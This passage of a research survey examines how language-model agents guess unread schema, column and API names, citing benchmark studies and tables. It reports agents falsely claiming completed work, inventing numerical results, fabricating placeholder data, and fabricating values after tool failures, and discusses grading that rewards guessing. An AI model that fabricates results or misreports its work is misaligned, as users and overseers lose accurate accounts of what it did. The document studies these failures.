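Some small newer models still fail this test, but models trained to reason at length do far better. In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025), GPT-4o-mini scored 1.65% and GPT-4.1-nano scored 2.80% when answering directly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4.1-nano's score to 14.35% but barely changed GPT-4o-mini's. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length, scored 94.0% on a tenth of the test, possibly because it can write down what the swap means before it judges the code.

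### Swapped symbols and new symbols

A related experiment separates the difficulty of learning a new rule from the difficulty of giving up an old one. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a program in a small programming language, along with the language's full rules, and asked for the final values of the variables. One version swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` subtracted and `-` added. Another replaced the operators with symbols from a rare ancient script. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for 162 short programs, with the rules written in one of two notations.

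| Model | Normal operators | Swapped operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning step by step | 78 | 2 | 38 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

In both altered versions, the model had to follow rules from the prompt. But only the swapped operators already had another meaning, and most models did much worse with them than with the unfamiliar symbols. Most could also match the rules to descriptions in ordinary language, so poor understanding of the notation is an unlikely cause. The unfamiliar symbols take more tokens, which would normally make that version harder. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) uses a similar design with single-token symbols to remove this difference.

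Gemini 2.5 Pro handled both versions well only when the programs were simple. On very large, automatically generated programs, it scored 69% with normal operators, 49% with unfamiliar symbols and 26% with swapped ones. A model that overcomes a habit in an easy task can therefore still return to it in a harder one.

### Libraries that have changed

Library updates create the same kind of conflict naturally. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to popular Python libraries such as NumPy and pandas. All the changes came after December 2023, and the models had learned from older data. Each model had to write a short example using the changed function, given either a brief description of the change or that description and the full documentation.

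The researchers checked whether the code at least partly adopted the change and, if it did, whether it ran in the new version of the library. With only the description, 74.6% of the examples adopted the change, and 42.6% of those ran. Documentation raised the figures to 92.9% and 66.4%. The table breaks down the results with documentation, averaged over the models.

| Type of change | Number | Adopted the change | Ran, of those that adopted it |
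|---|---|---|---|
| Library replaces an old function | 45 | 94.8% | 77.2% |
| Library modifies an existing function | 128 | 87.1% | 58.2% |
| Library adds a new function | 97 | 96.7% | 63.7% |

Modified functions had the worst results. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a familiar function with a slightly different signature creates a stronger conflict than a completely new one. But CodeLlama-13B accounts for most of the gap in the last column, since only 14% of its code for modified functions ran. Without that model, the averages for modified and new functions are both about 63%. The gap in adoption remains, but the test was stricter for modified functions. Their code had to reflect the particular change, while code for a new function only had to attempt to use it.

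The errors give only limited evidence that models fell back on the old API. The researchers examined the failures that remained after they also asked models to reason step by step and check their own code. In 195 of 2,970 attempts, the model ignored the change, and in 781 it adopted the change but the code did not run. Only about 32 attempts, roughly 1%, used only the old function. Another 208 or so had wrong parameters, but the labels don't show how many of these came from the old signature. GPT-5 mini assigned the labels, which matched human judgement in 45 of 50 cases.

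Tests that supply only a version number don't measure whether a model ignores a signature in its prompt. Ashik and colleagues cite GitChameleon 2.0, a benchmark in which models write code for a particular version of a library and the best succeed about half the time. A failure there may mean that the model never learned the right signature.

### A prediction for tables and libraries

These results suggest that when a table or library is in the context, a model is most likely to get a particular name wrong if it looks familiar except for that name. Errors should be less likely if all of it is plainly unfamiliar. None of these studies tested this prediction directly by varying both how familiar a table is and how many of its columns have changed.

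The penguins table shows the reasoning. If only one column has a new name, `beak_len`, the others still point to the well-known dataset and make `bill_length_mm` likely. With the earlier contributions of 5 from copying and 4 from recall, the real name has a probability of 73%. In an unfamiliar table, the expectation would be spread over several possible names. If four wrong names each received 1, the real name would have a probability of

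e^5 / (e^5 + 4e^1) ≈ 93%

This prediction applies to each name, not to the total number of errors. With these made-up figures, a script that uses 20 columns once each would contain about 0.27 wrong names on average if only one column had changed, and about 1.4 if the whole table were unfamiliar. An error in the familiar table could still be harder to notice, because everything around it would be correct.

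The comparison of swapped and unfamiliar symbols is the best evidence for the prediction, because both versions required new rules but only the swapped version conflicted with what the model had already learned. However, it tested what symbols mean rather than which names a table contains, and it changed many operators at once. The results for modified library functions also support the prediction but depend heavily on one model. The effect of familiarity on factual answers supports it too, but mainly in some models or after a model has committed to an answer.

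Other results suggest that the effect may be small in strong models. Most of them followed a single clear statement, even about famous subjects. GPT-4 lost only about 2 points when researchers renamed some of the columns in a database schema and left the rest alone, which is close to the high-risk case. That average includes names the model had little reason to expect, so the effect could be larger for a few very familiar names. The Opus agent that coped with completely renamed databases is weaker evidence against the prediction, because a database with all new names no longer looks familiar.

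The prediction doesn't apply when the model hasn't read the artefact. Without documentation, models made far more errors with rare cloud functions than with common ones, so unfamiliar artefacts are riskier in that case. A familiar table with one renamed column would still cause an error, because nothing in the context would contradict the old name. If the model writes the old name before opening the file, the guess is already in the context, and the tests with earlier answers and with corrections both suggest that reading the file may not completely undo the guess's effect.

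## How often do agents describe or use an artefact they have not read?

How often agents use names they have not read depends on why they lack the real ones. Some agents start work without reading a relevant file they could have read. Others look for a file, table or record that does not exist, or call the right tool and get back nothing usable. Published error rates often combine these cases. Many benchmarks also score only the final result, which can be correct even if the agent began with an invented name.

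### Guessing a schema that the agent could open

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* gives the most detailed account of agents that had the tools to read an artefact before using it. Its researchers read 900 runs by hand, 30 for each of three open-weight models on each of ten tasks. The models were Granite 4 Small (32 billion parameters), Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) and DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion), all run without extended reasoning. The agents could list a database's tables, print its schema, read files and run Python, with one tool call per round and at most 20 rounds. File names and data changed from run to run, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

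The simplest database task had four tables, and the agent had to join two of them to answer one question. In all 30 runs, DeepSeek listed the tables and read the schema before querying the data, and it always answered correctly. Granite first tried to query a table called `orders`, but the real name was `enterprise_orders`. In its 13 correct runs, it got an error message, listed the tables, guessed a column name, got another error and then read the schema. In some of the other runs, it learned the real table name but kept guessing column names without using the schema tool.

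Maverick was less consistent. In some runs it first guessed names such as `orders`, `region` and `order_total`, then read the schema after an error. It still answered correctly in 28 of 30 runs.

| Database task | Granite, correct runs of 30 | Maverick, correct runs of 30 | DeepSeek, correct runs of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, four tables | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Six questions, the same four tables | 5 | 13 | 14 |
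| One question, six tables | 19 | 19 | 20 |

All 37 of Granite's correct runs began with guessed names. The database rejected the guesses and the agent recovered, so the final answers alone would not reveal them. Agents that read the schema first did not consistently score higher. DeepSeek read it first but was barely more accurate than Maverick on the two harder tasks, where most of DeepSeek's errors had other causes. On six questions, for example, it sometimes checked the format of order statuses in the table but not the format of regions.

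In an easier version of the simplest task, the instructions told Granite to start with the schema tool, and its score rose from 13 to 30 correct runs out of 30. Granite could therefore use the tool, and its guessing depended partly on what the prompt asked for. But 30 runs give only a rough rate, since an agent that never guesses in 30 runs could still have a true guessing rate of up to about 10%.

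### Wrong columns behind correct answers

Guesses can be harder to notice when an agent works with files. In another task from the same study, the agent had to count the customers in a CSV file and calculate their average age. Maverick succeeded in 22 of 30 runs. In 21 of those 22, it first wrote code for a column that did not exist, such as `age` instead of `AGE_YRS`.

Maverick's code either checked whether the column existed or caught the error from the missing column, so it kept running and produced an average age of 0.0 or a count of 0 customers. Maverick then read the output, identified the result as wrong, looked at the file's header and corrected the code.

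At least 70% of the runs therefore used a column name the agent had not read. A benchmark that scored only the final answers would show 73% success and no sign of guessing. The correction also depended on the result being implausible. An average age of zero is clearly wrong, but zero orders from a particular region might be true.

### What a preview leaves out

An agent can open a file and still not read what it needs. One of the harder tasks had four CSV files and six questions, and DeepSeek answered all six correctly in 20 of 30 runs. In the ten failed runs, it had looked at only the first few lines of each file before writing code. It got the real column names from the headers but guessed how the columns recorded regions or order statuses. In some runs it took "East" to include the Northeast and Southeast, although the data treated these as separate regions.

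A short preview will often miss uncommon values. If the rows are in random order and a value appears in a share p of them, the chance that the first k rows include it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a region accounts for 5% of the rows, a five-row preview has a 23% chance of including it, and a 20-row preview has a 64% chance. Listing every distinct value in the column always shows it. DeepSeek ran such a query in 27 of its 30 runs on the simplest database task, so it checked values far more consistently there than in the CSV files.

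A preview was sometimes enough. In a task with four files and only one question, DeepSeek sampled each file, picked the relevant one and succeeded in all 30 runs. Reading a whole file did not guarantee success. Granite read the customer file in full but estimated the count and average from the text instead of running code, and it failed all 30 runs.

### Guesses and false assertions

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, distinguished unchecked guesses from claims that the agent presented as fact when they labelled agents' errors. They gave nine models 224 office tasks in copies of four online services: Slack (messages), Box (files), Linear (project management) and Google Calendar. The agents wrote code that sent requests to each service's API.

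In one condition, the prompt contained little more than the service's name and web address, so the agent had to discover the API's endpoints (the addresses for its individual operations) by trying them. Another condition added the service's documentation to the prompt. The researchers compared the service's data before and after each run and counted any unrequested change as a failure.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled the errors in about 4,000 runs. Its instructions defined an assumption error as guessing a default or an API's behaviour without checking. They defined a hallucination as stating invented information as truth. Two examples show how differently these errors can develop:

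- gpt-oss-120b asked Linear for `issueStates`, which does not exist. Linear suggested `workflowStates`, and the agent corrected the name.
- Gemini 3 Flash opened a private conversation in Slack and received its ID. Two steps later, it used a different, invented ID, which Slack rejected.

An agent can make an error that looks like a guess even after reading the correct information. In the Slack example, the agent already had the correct ID in its context but overrode it.

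The table shows the share of runs with each type of error, combining the two conditions. DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest score on the tasks without documentation, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest.

| Type of error | All nine models | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning failures, including unchecked guesses | 53.6% | 32.0% | 86.5% |
| Parameter errors, including invented IDs and names | 43.3% | 24.1% | 80.9% |
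| Other hallucinations, such as false claims of success | 36.8% | 12.3% | 61.7% |
| Wrong or nonexistent endpoints | 10.3% | 5.7% | 35.0% |

These categories are too broad to give a rate for guessing alone. Reasoning failures cover 16 kinds of error, and parameter errors also include real parameters with badly formatted values. Gemini 3 Flash labelled the runs of all nine agents, including its own.

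Documentation reduced the share of runs with hallucinations by 21.2 percentage points. The average across runs with and without documentation was 36.8%, so the rates must have been about 47% without it and 26% with it. Endpoint errors fell from about 20% to 0.5%, but other kinds of false claims remained common.

In July 2025, after most of the models had finished training, Box released an API for hubs, which are shared collections of content. Documentation raised the models' average score by 19.0 points on hub tasks, compared with 3.4 on other Box tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 gained about 32 points on hub tasks and lost 1 on the others. This matches the results for cloud functions, where documentation helped most with functions that models had rarely seen.

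The runs also contain evidence that agents don't usually ignore their tools. Gemini 3 Flash identified attempts to recover from a problem in 3,625 runs. The agent searched for the correct value in 79.8% of these and repeated a failed action unchanged in 12.1%. For most models, runs with such a search scored higher, although this does not prove that the search caused the higher scores.

### Reporting work that did not happen

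False claims about completed work are more serious than wrong names, because they hide the failure from the user. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a hub in Box and add eight files to it. Without documentation, it found the files but tried to put them in a "collection", an older Box feature. The API returned only empty values, and the one existing collection was called Favorites. The agent still claimed in its final message that it had created the hub, added all eight files and verified the result. With documentation, it used the right endpoints and completed the task.

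Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found similar claims in data analysis in *IDA-Bench*. They built 25 prediction tasks from recent notebooks on Kaggle, a website where people share datasets and analyses. A language model played the user and gave instructions step by step, while the agent could run Python on the data. They tested six agents, using models from the first half of 2025, and the best three matched the human analyst's result in 40% of the tasks.

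Some of the false reports were small. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said it had optimised a model's settings when it had only chosen them. Others were more serious. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes summarised an entire analysis without writing or running any code, and even invented numerical results. o3 averaged 1.08 pieces of code per task, compared with 7 to 12 for the other agents, and only 12% of its runs produced a valid results file.

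Those figures suggest that o3 often did little of the requested work, but they do not measure how often it lied about that work. Some of its invalid runs may have failed for another reason, such as a time limit. Li and colleagues give examples of invented work but no overall rate.

They also list mismatched column names in the agents' results files as a cause of failure. For example, an agent might write a lower-case letter instead of the required capital. The benchmark supplied a sample file with the correct format, so an agent that made this mistake had either not looked at the sample or not copied it exactly. Either way, the error is not evidence that the agent invented columns in the input data.

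Agents also made assumptions about their own earlier work. When a block of code failed halfway, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes continued as if the whole block had run, so its next code referred to variables that did not exist. The agent could have checked which variables it had, just as it could have checked a table's columns.

### Files and records that do not exist

Agents also refer to files that do not exist. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* reports that Granite sometimes tried to run a script called `analyze.py` or `regional_analysis.py` before anyone had written it. The paper suggests that Granite did this either because running a script with a suitable name is a likely next step in such a conversation, or because it chose the tool for running files when it needed the one for running code.

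The error message was enough for some runs to recover. In one, Granite wrote the missing script and then ran it. In other runs, it gave up on Python and guessed the answer from the data it had read. One guess was 305,460, when the correct total was 920,968.

A missing record can cause a less visible error. Some questions were about a company that was not in the database, so the correct answer was 0. DeepSeek and Maverick sometimes found the company missing but used one with a similar name instead. In other runs, DeepSeek dropped the company from the query and counted the orders of all companies. DeepSeek often mentioned the substitution while working, but the answer it saved was still wrong.

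Telling DeepSeek to read the schema first and to answer 0 if the company was missing raised its score on this task from 52.9% to 87.5%, averaged over eight sets of 30 runs. The comparison does not show how much each instruction contributed, but DeepSeek already tended to read the schema, which suggests that the rule about missing companies mattered more.

The opposite mistake also occurred. In four of its 11 failures on the task with six tables, Granite read the schema and then reported that it could not calculate the revenue because a table called `order_items` was missing. The calculation did not need that table, since another one recorded the amount of each order. Many sales databases have a table with that name, so a learned expectation is a plausible cause.

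In all ten of its failures on the same task, DeepSeek multiplied an order's amount by the product's base price, although the amount was already the total. The researchers attribute this to the irrelevant price table, which DeepSeek may have used because it was there. The error could also come from training, since code for sales data often multiplies a price by a quantity. Either way, DeepSeek had read the schema but misunderstood it.

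Some agents invented the data itself. Maverick once had to copy seven lines from a text file but wrote placeholders such as "Line 5 content". In another run, its Python code kept failing, so it made up a total of 100 customers with an average age of 35.5 and saved these figures as the answer. In the task with four CSV files, Granite sometimes created database tables, filled them with fake records and used them to answer.

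The study describes only these two placeholder answers among Maverick's 300 runs, though it does not count all such cases. Guessed column names were far more common, appearing in at least 21 of 30 runs on one task alone. A rate that combined the two would mostly reflect guessed column names, many of which the agent later corrected.

### Tools that return nothing usable

Sometimes an agent chooses the right tool and uses it correctly, but the tool fails. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues tested this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) with 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems, such as a bank's or a hospital's. Each question asked for an exact value that only the tool could supply, such as an account balance. The software forced the model to call the tool and then returned an unusable result, however often the model retried.

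The benchmark has eight types of failure. Server errors and timeouts return the status `error`, but the other six return `ok` even though the value is missing, hidden, outdated or unreadable.

The researchers counted an answer as dishonest in two cases. In a fabrication, the model presented a value without warning that it might be unreliable. In an unfaithful refusal, it gave a false reason for declining, such as claiming that it could not access account balances when it had a tool for that. Their main analysis covers 688 questions. It excludes another 336 that asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so a refusal on those grounds would have been truthful.

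Most of the tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the percentage of dishonest answers with a neutral prompt and with an instruction to base the answer on the value from the tool. Each percentage covers 86 questions.

| What the tool returned | Status | Neutral prompt | Prompt to use the tool's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden value, shown as `[REDACTED]` | `ok` | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| An unreadable value, such as `#Zx!!` | `ok` | 16.3% | 23.3% |
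| Outdated information or an unavailable value | `ok` | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| A result without the necessary field | `ok` | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| No data | `ok` | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| A result that breaks off before the value | `ok` | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| A server error | `error` | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| A timeout | `error` | 1.2% | 0.0% |

With the prompt to use the tool's value, 14.1% of all answers were dishonest, nearly all of them fabrications. This rate depends on the benchmark's mix of failures. Six of the eight failure types carry no signal, and dishonest answers averaged 18.8% across those six. If only one failure in ten lacked a signal, the overall rate would be about 1.9%. The study does not estimate how common each type is in practice.

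The definition of a fabrication also covers both inventing a balance of, say, $4,182.30 and reporting that the balance is `#Zx!!`. A user would probably notice the unreadable value but would have no reason to doubt the invented one. Because the rates combine both, they do not show how often the model made up a believable figure. Only one of 5,111 answers included a warning about a doubtful value.

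The researchers also tested prompts from three software frameworks for building agents. The share of dishonest answers was 12.1% with smolagents, 13.4% with LlamaIndex and 24.7% with CrewAI. The LlamaIndex and CrewAI figures come from a different procedure, so they aren't directly comparable with the smolagents figure. The researchers examined prompts from nine frameworks in total, and none included instructions for what to do if a tool failed.

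Three other models also fabricated more answers when the prompt told them to use the tool's value. The increase was 17.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 15.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 6.2 for gpt-oss-120b. An instruction meant to tie answers to real data can therefore increase fabrication when the data are unusable.

A prompt that named failure as an option helped much more. It required the model to write a line stating whether the retrieval had succeeded before it answered, and the dishonesty rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. But every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so the test cannot show whether this instruction makes a model reject good results.

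A larger Gemini model labelled the answers, and one person checked only 30 of them, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the gap between the two kinds of failure is too large for a few wrong labels to explain.

The same difference helps explain errors in the other studies. Granite corrected its guessed table names when the database rejected them, and gpt-oss-120b corrected an endpoint when Linear suggested another. But Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed success after Box returned empty values without an error message, and Maverick's own code returned an average of zero for a missing column instead of letting it cause an error. An agent can still notice such a problem, as Maverick's corrections show, but it has to infer it from the result.

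### How common the failure is now

There is no reliable current rate. None of these studies tested the strongest models of autumn 2026, and behaviour differed greatly even among models from the same year. On the simplest database task, DeepSeek V3.1 always read the schema first, while Granite typically guessed.

Newer training seems to help. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, DeepSeek V3 scored 59.4% on the full benchmark, while V3.1, which has the same architecture, scored 92.2%. The researchers attribute the improvement to further training for agent tasks. But the benchmark covers much more than reading schemas, so the gain is only indirect evidence that V3.1 guesses less.

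The Claude Opus 5.5 agent's high score on new databases also suggests that invented names now rarely cause strong agents to give wrong final answers on similar tasks. The score does not show whether the agent guessed names before checking them.

Suppose an agent uses a wrong, unread name in a share g of its runs and notices the error in a share d of those cases. The share of runs in which the error remains is then

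g × (1 − d)

For Maverick on the age task, g was at least 70%. At 70%, an agent that notices 95% of its errors leaves an uncorrected name in 3.5% of runs, and one that notices only half does so in 35%. A newer model can therefore improve its score by guessing less often or by catching more of its wrong guesses. These improvements look the same on a task with obvious errors, but only guessing less helps when a wrong result looks plausible. To tell them apart, researchers would have to record whether the agent read each artefact before using its names, as well as whether the final answer was correct.

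## Why does a model guess when it could look or say it does not know?

An agent that invents a column name could often have opened the file instead, and a model without access to the file could have said so. There are three main explanations. Tests and training may reward a guess more than "I don't know". A familiar name may stop a model from saying that it lacks information. Models may also have had little practice in looking first, because the code they learned from rarely shows anyone doing it. More than one of these explanations can be true. Most of the evidence comes from factual questions and arithmetic, not from files or schemas.

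### What grading rewards

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong or blank answer earns 0, a student should never leave a question blank. The paper proves that abstaining is likewise never the best response for a language model under right-or-wrong grading. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" scores 0.

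"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a model repairs software and succeeds only if the repair passes a set of tests. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, which gives developers who want high scores a reason to prefer the model that guesses.

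A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points and the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)k

Answering is better than abstaining only if this is above 0. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and setting the penalty at

k = t / (1 − t)

With this penalty, answering raises the expected score exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so the model should abstain. At 95% confidence, it is 0.5 points, so the model should answer.

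### Guessing compared with looking

The same arithmetic can describe a model that can open a file, though the paper does not make this extension. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0. A lookup always gives the right name but loses 0.15 points for the time and computation it takes, so it scores 0.85. If the model's confidence is accurate, guessing at 90% confidence scores 0.90 on average, and the model does better by not opening the file. At 80% confidence, guessing scores 0.80 on average, and the model does better by looking.

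If a wrong name loses 9 points, the guess at 90% confidence has an expected score of 0, which is much worse than looking. The model would now have to be more than 98.5% sure for guessing to have a higher expected score than looking.

Looking also becomes a better choice when a script needs many names, because one lookup reveals them all. In the earlier example of a script with 20 column references, the chance that all were right was about 67%, so guessing is worth less than the 0.85 from looking.

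But an agent can often try a name and open the file only if the software rejects it. Suppose a rejected attempt loses a further 0.05 points. Guessing first then scores 1 point if the name is right and 0.80 if it is wrong, which is better than looking first whenever the model is more than 25% confident. Maverick, which guessed a column name and then corrected it in most runs of the age task, may have lost little by guessing. This calculation assumes that the software rejects every wrong name, so it doesn't apply when the model guesses a real but wrong column and the code runs without an error.

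### Do models weigh costs and benefits?

The exam argument shows which behaviour scores best, but Kalai and colleagues did not test whether models trained under different grading rules guess less. Benchmarks also rank models after training, and training can use other rewards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that those rewards can also favour guessing. Developers often train a reward model, a network that scores answers, on human ratings, and people often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

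If models had learned to weigh benefits and drawbacks well, they would use tools mainly where the tools help. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested this with seven models on several tasks. In one task, the models described 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chats. Each model answered without web search, with compulsory search, and with a free choice of whether to search. The table covers five of the models, and its last column shows the score each would have received if it had searched exactly when searching improved its answer.

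| Model | No search | Always search | Free choice | How often it chose to search | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.88 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |

Mistral never searched, although searching on every question would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83. Llama always searched. The best policy searched on 39% of the questions. GPT-5.5 searched almost as often, but its score did not improve, apparently because it searched on the wrong questions.

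The hindsight score is too high to be a realistic target because it takes the better of two answers to each question. It therefore benefits from random variation, and no model could know in advance which answer would be better. Web search can also make answers worse, as it did for 32% of the 150 questions that GPT-OSS-120B had answered well without it. A schema is a more reliable source for column names, so a model has less reason to avoid looking one up.

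Even so, these results don't suggest that models calculate carefully. Training may still have rewarded guessing, but if so, it produced very different habits in different models.

### When a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, declines to answer. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that often correspond to a recognisable concept. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. They traced the process as follows:

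1. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something.
2. An unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin leaves these features active, and the model declines.
3. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

The researchers tested this by strengthening the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport.

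The same process can go wrong even when researchers do not interfere. The model was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and named a famous one that he did not write, but when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name one. Some of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, and when the researchers weakened them enough, the model declined that question too. Recognising his name had apparently suppressed the refusal even though the model could not recall any of his papers.

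Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar signals in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a subject as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and unknown if every answer was wrong. Some directions in the models' vector space were active almost only for known subjects, and others almost only for unknown ones.

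Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the smallest Gemma model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. In one example, it also refused a question about a famous player. Removing this direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals, while strengthening the "known" direction reduced them only slightly. All these effects were weaker in the larger models. The "unknown" direction also reduced later heads' attention to the subject's name, which interferes with the recall route described earlier.

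### Could a familiar table have the same effect?

A familiar name might cause the same error. A file called `penguins.csv` resembles a well-known dataset, so its name could stop the model from saying "I haven't seen this file", even if the user's copy has different columns. In the Karpathy example, the model similarly recognised the name but did not know the particular fact.

Neither study tested schemas, packages or APIs, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that the signals they found may be specific to recalling facts. The models also had no tools, so the studies can't show whether recognition stops a model from opening a file. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) suggests one way it could. In prompts for agents, the surrounding instructions make the model tend to call a tool by default, and the meaning of the request can suppress that tendency. A request about a familiar dataset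 might suppress a call the model should make, but this is speculation.

A model can also give a familiar name when the prompt describes someone or something less well known. In an example from *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), the description fits Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur, but the model answers Elon Musk because the words in the prompt activate strong associations with the more famous person. This resembles the error a model makes when it sees a table's real columns but writes those of a better-known table.

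False recognition can't explain every guess. Granite guessed table and column names in a database created for the test, so it could not have known them. It may have relied on what sales databases usually contain, which is different from mistaking this database for one it knew.

The evidence for the mechanism is also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had to change the features by large amounts to affect the answers, and activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude they have found only part of the process.

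### Needing a tool and using it

If false recognition fully explained why models guess, a model that wrongly skipped a tool should show no internal sign of needing it. Researchers look for such signs with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors.

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. They then offered the models a calculator for the arithmetic and a search tool for the factual questions. The table shows the two kinds of mistake as percentages of all questions of each type.

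| Model | Arithmetic: needed but not used | Arithmetic: used but not needed | Factual: needed but not used | Factual: used but not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5 | 12.0 | 18.7 | 23.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1 | 8.4 | 15.9 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.0 | 15.0 | 20.1 | 12.7 |

The models had no consistent bias towards guessing or using a tool. Qwen3-8B used the calculator far too often but searched too rarely. Llama 3.2 3B used the calculator in only about a quarter of the cases where it needed one.

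Probes could often predict from a model's vectors whether it needed a tool. Cheng and colleagues found that most mistakes occurred when the model's action didn't match this internal signal. Either the model didn't call a tool when the signal indicated that it needed one, or it called a tool when the signal indicated that it didn't. They call this a "knowing-doing gap".

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports a similar result for six models. Given one question that needed a tool and one that did not, a probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, before the model had written anything. The signal was present even in Llama models whose answers did not reflect it.

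These results suggest that many skipped lookups are not cases of false recognition. But a probe can succeed without measuring the model's own estimate of its ability. In arithmetic, it might detect long numbers, which make a problem harder. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker signal for factual questions, whose wording reveals less about their difficulty.

### Being right and having read

The probes predict whether a model will answer correctly, not whether it has read the source. A model may be 95% sure that a penguins table has a column called `species`, and be right, without having opened the file. Even if its confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 95% of the time when it is this sure, the name is still ungrounded.

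Training can also make a model's confidence less reliable. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave its answers closely matched how often it was right, and afterwards the match was worse.

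To be calibrated about what it has read, a model would have to distinguish between names it copied from a file and names it only predicted. None of these experiments tested that ability.

### What training shows and rewards

Much public code uses files whose contents don't appear in the code. A script might load `sales.csv` and then calculate a total for each `region`. The author had looked at the file, but the script shows neither that step nor the file's contents. To predict the script well, a model has to produce `region` without seeing the column list, so training on such code gives models a lot of practice in naming unseen columns. Notebooks that print a table's first rows before using it are an exception. This explanation is plausible, but measuring how much it affects agents would take a training experiment.

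Reinforcement learning could strengthen the habit of guessing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a common method in which a program checks only the final answer. A correct guess then gets the same reward as a correct answer based on reading the file. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in which training improves whatever the grader measures instead of the underlying work.

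*VeriCUA* (2026) changes the reward to address this. It trains a model to judge whether agents that operate a computer have completed their tasks, and the model can run extra checks before deciding. Skipping those checks increases both the reward for a correct judgement and the penalty for a wrong one. The earlier calculation similarly had a small penalty for looking and a large one for a wrong guess.

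However, a reward for the final answer can also teach a model to look. If the column names are different in every training task, most guesses fail. In the earlier example, a guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.30, compared with 0.85 for looking. Attempts that read the file would score higher, and training would make them more common. This may be why DeepSeek V3.1 read the schema first so consistently on the simplest database task. What a model learns from reinforcement learning therefore depends partly on whether it can solve the training tasks from memory.

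### Does reasoning training lead models to invent tools?

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to reason makes it more likely to invent tools. They wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools and withheld that tool. In one test, the user named the tool but the model had no tools. In the other, the model had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response in both was to say that the necessary tool was missing.

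The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on tasks that required tools. One version called tools directly, while the other had to write out its reasoning first. The data and rewards were otherwise the same. The table shows how often each version invented or misused a tool, and its score on the tool tasks.

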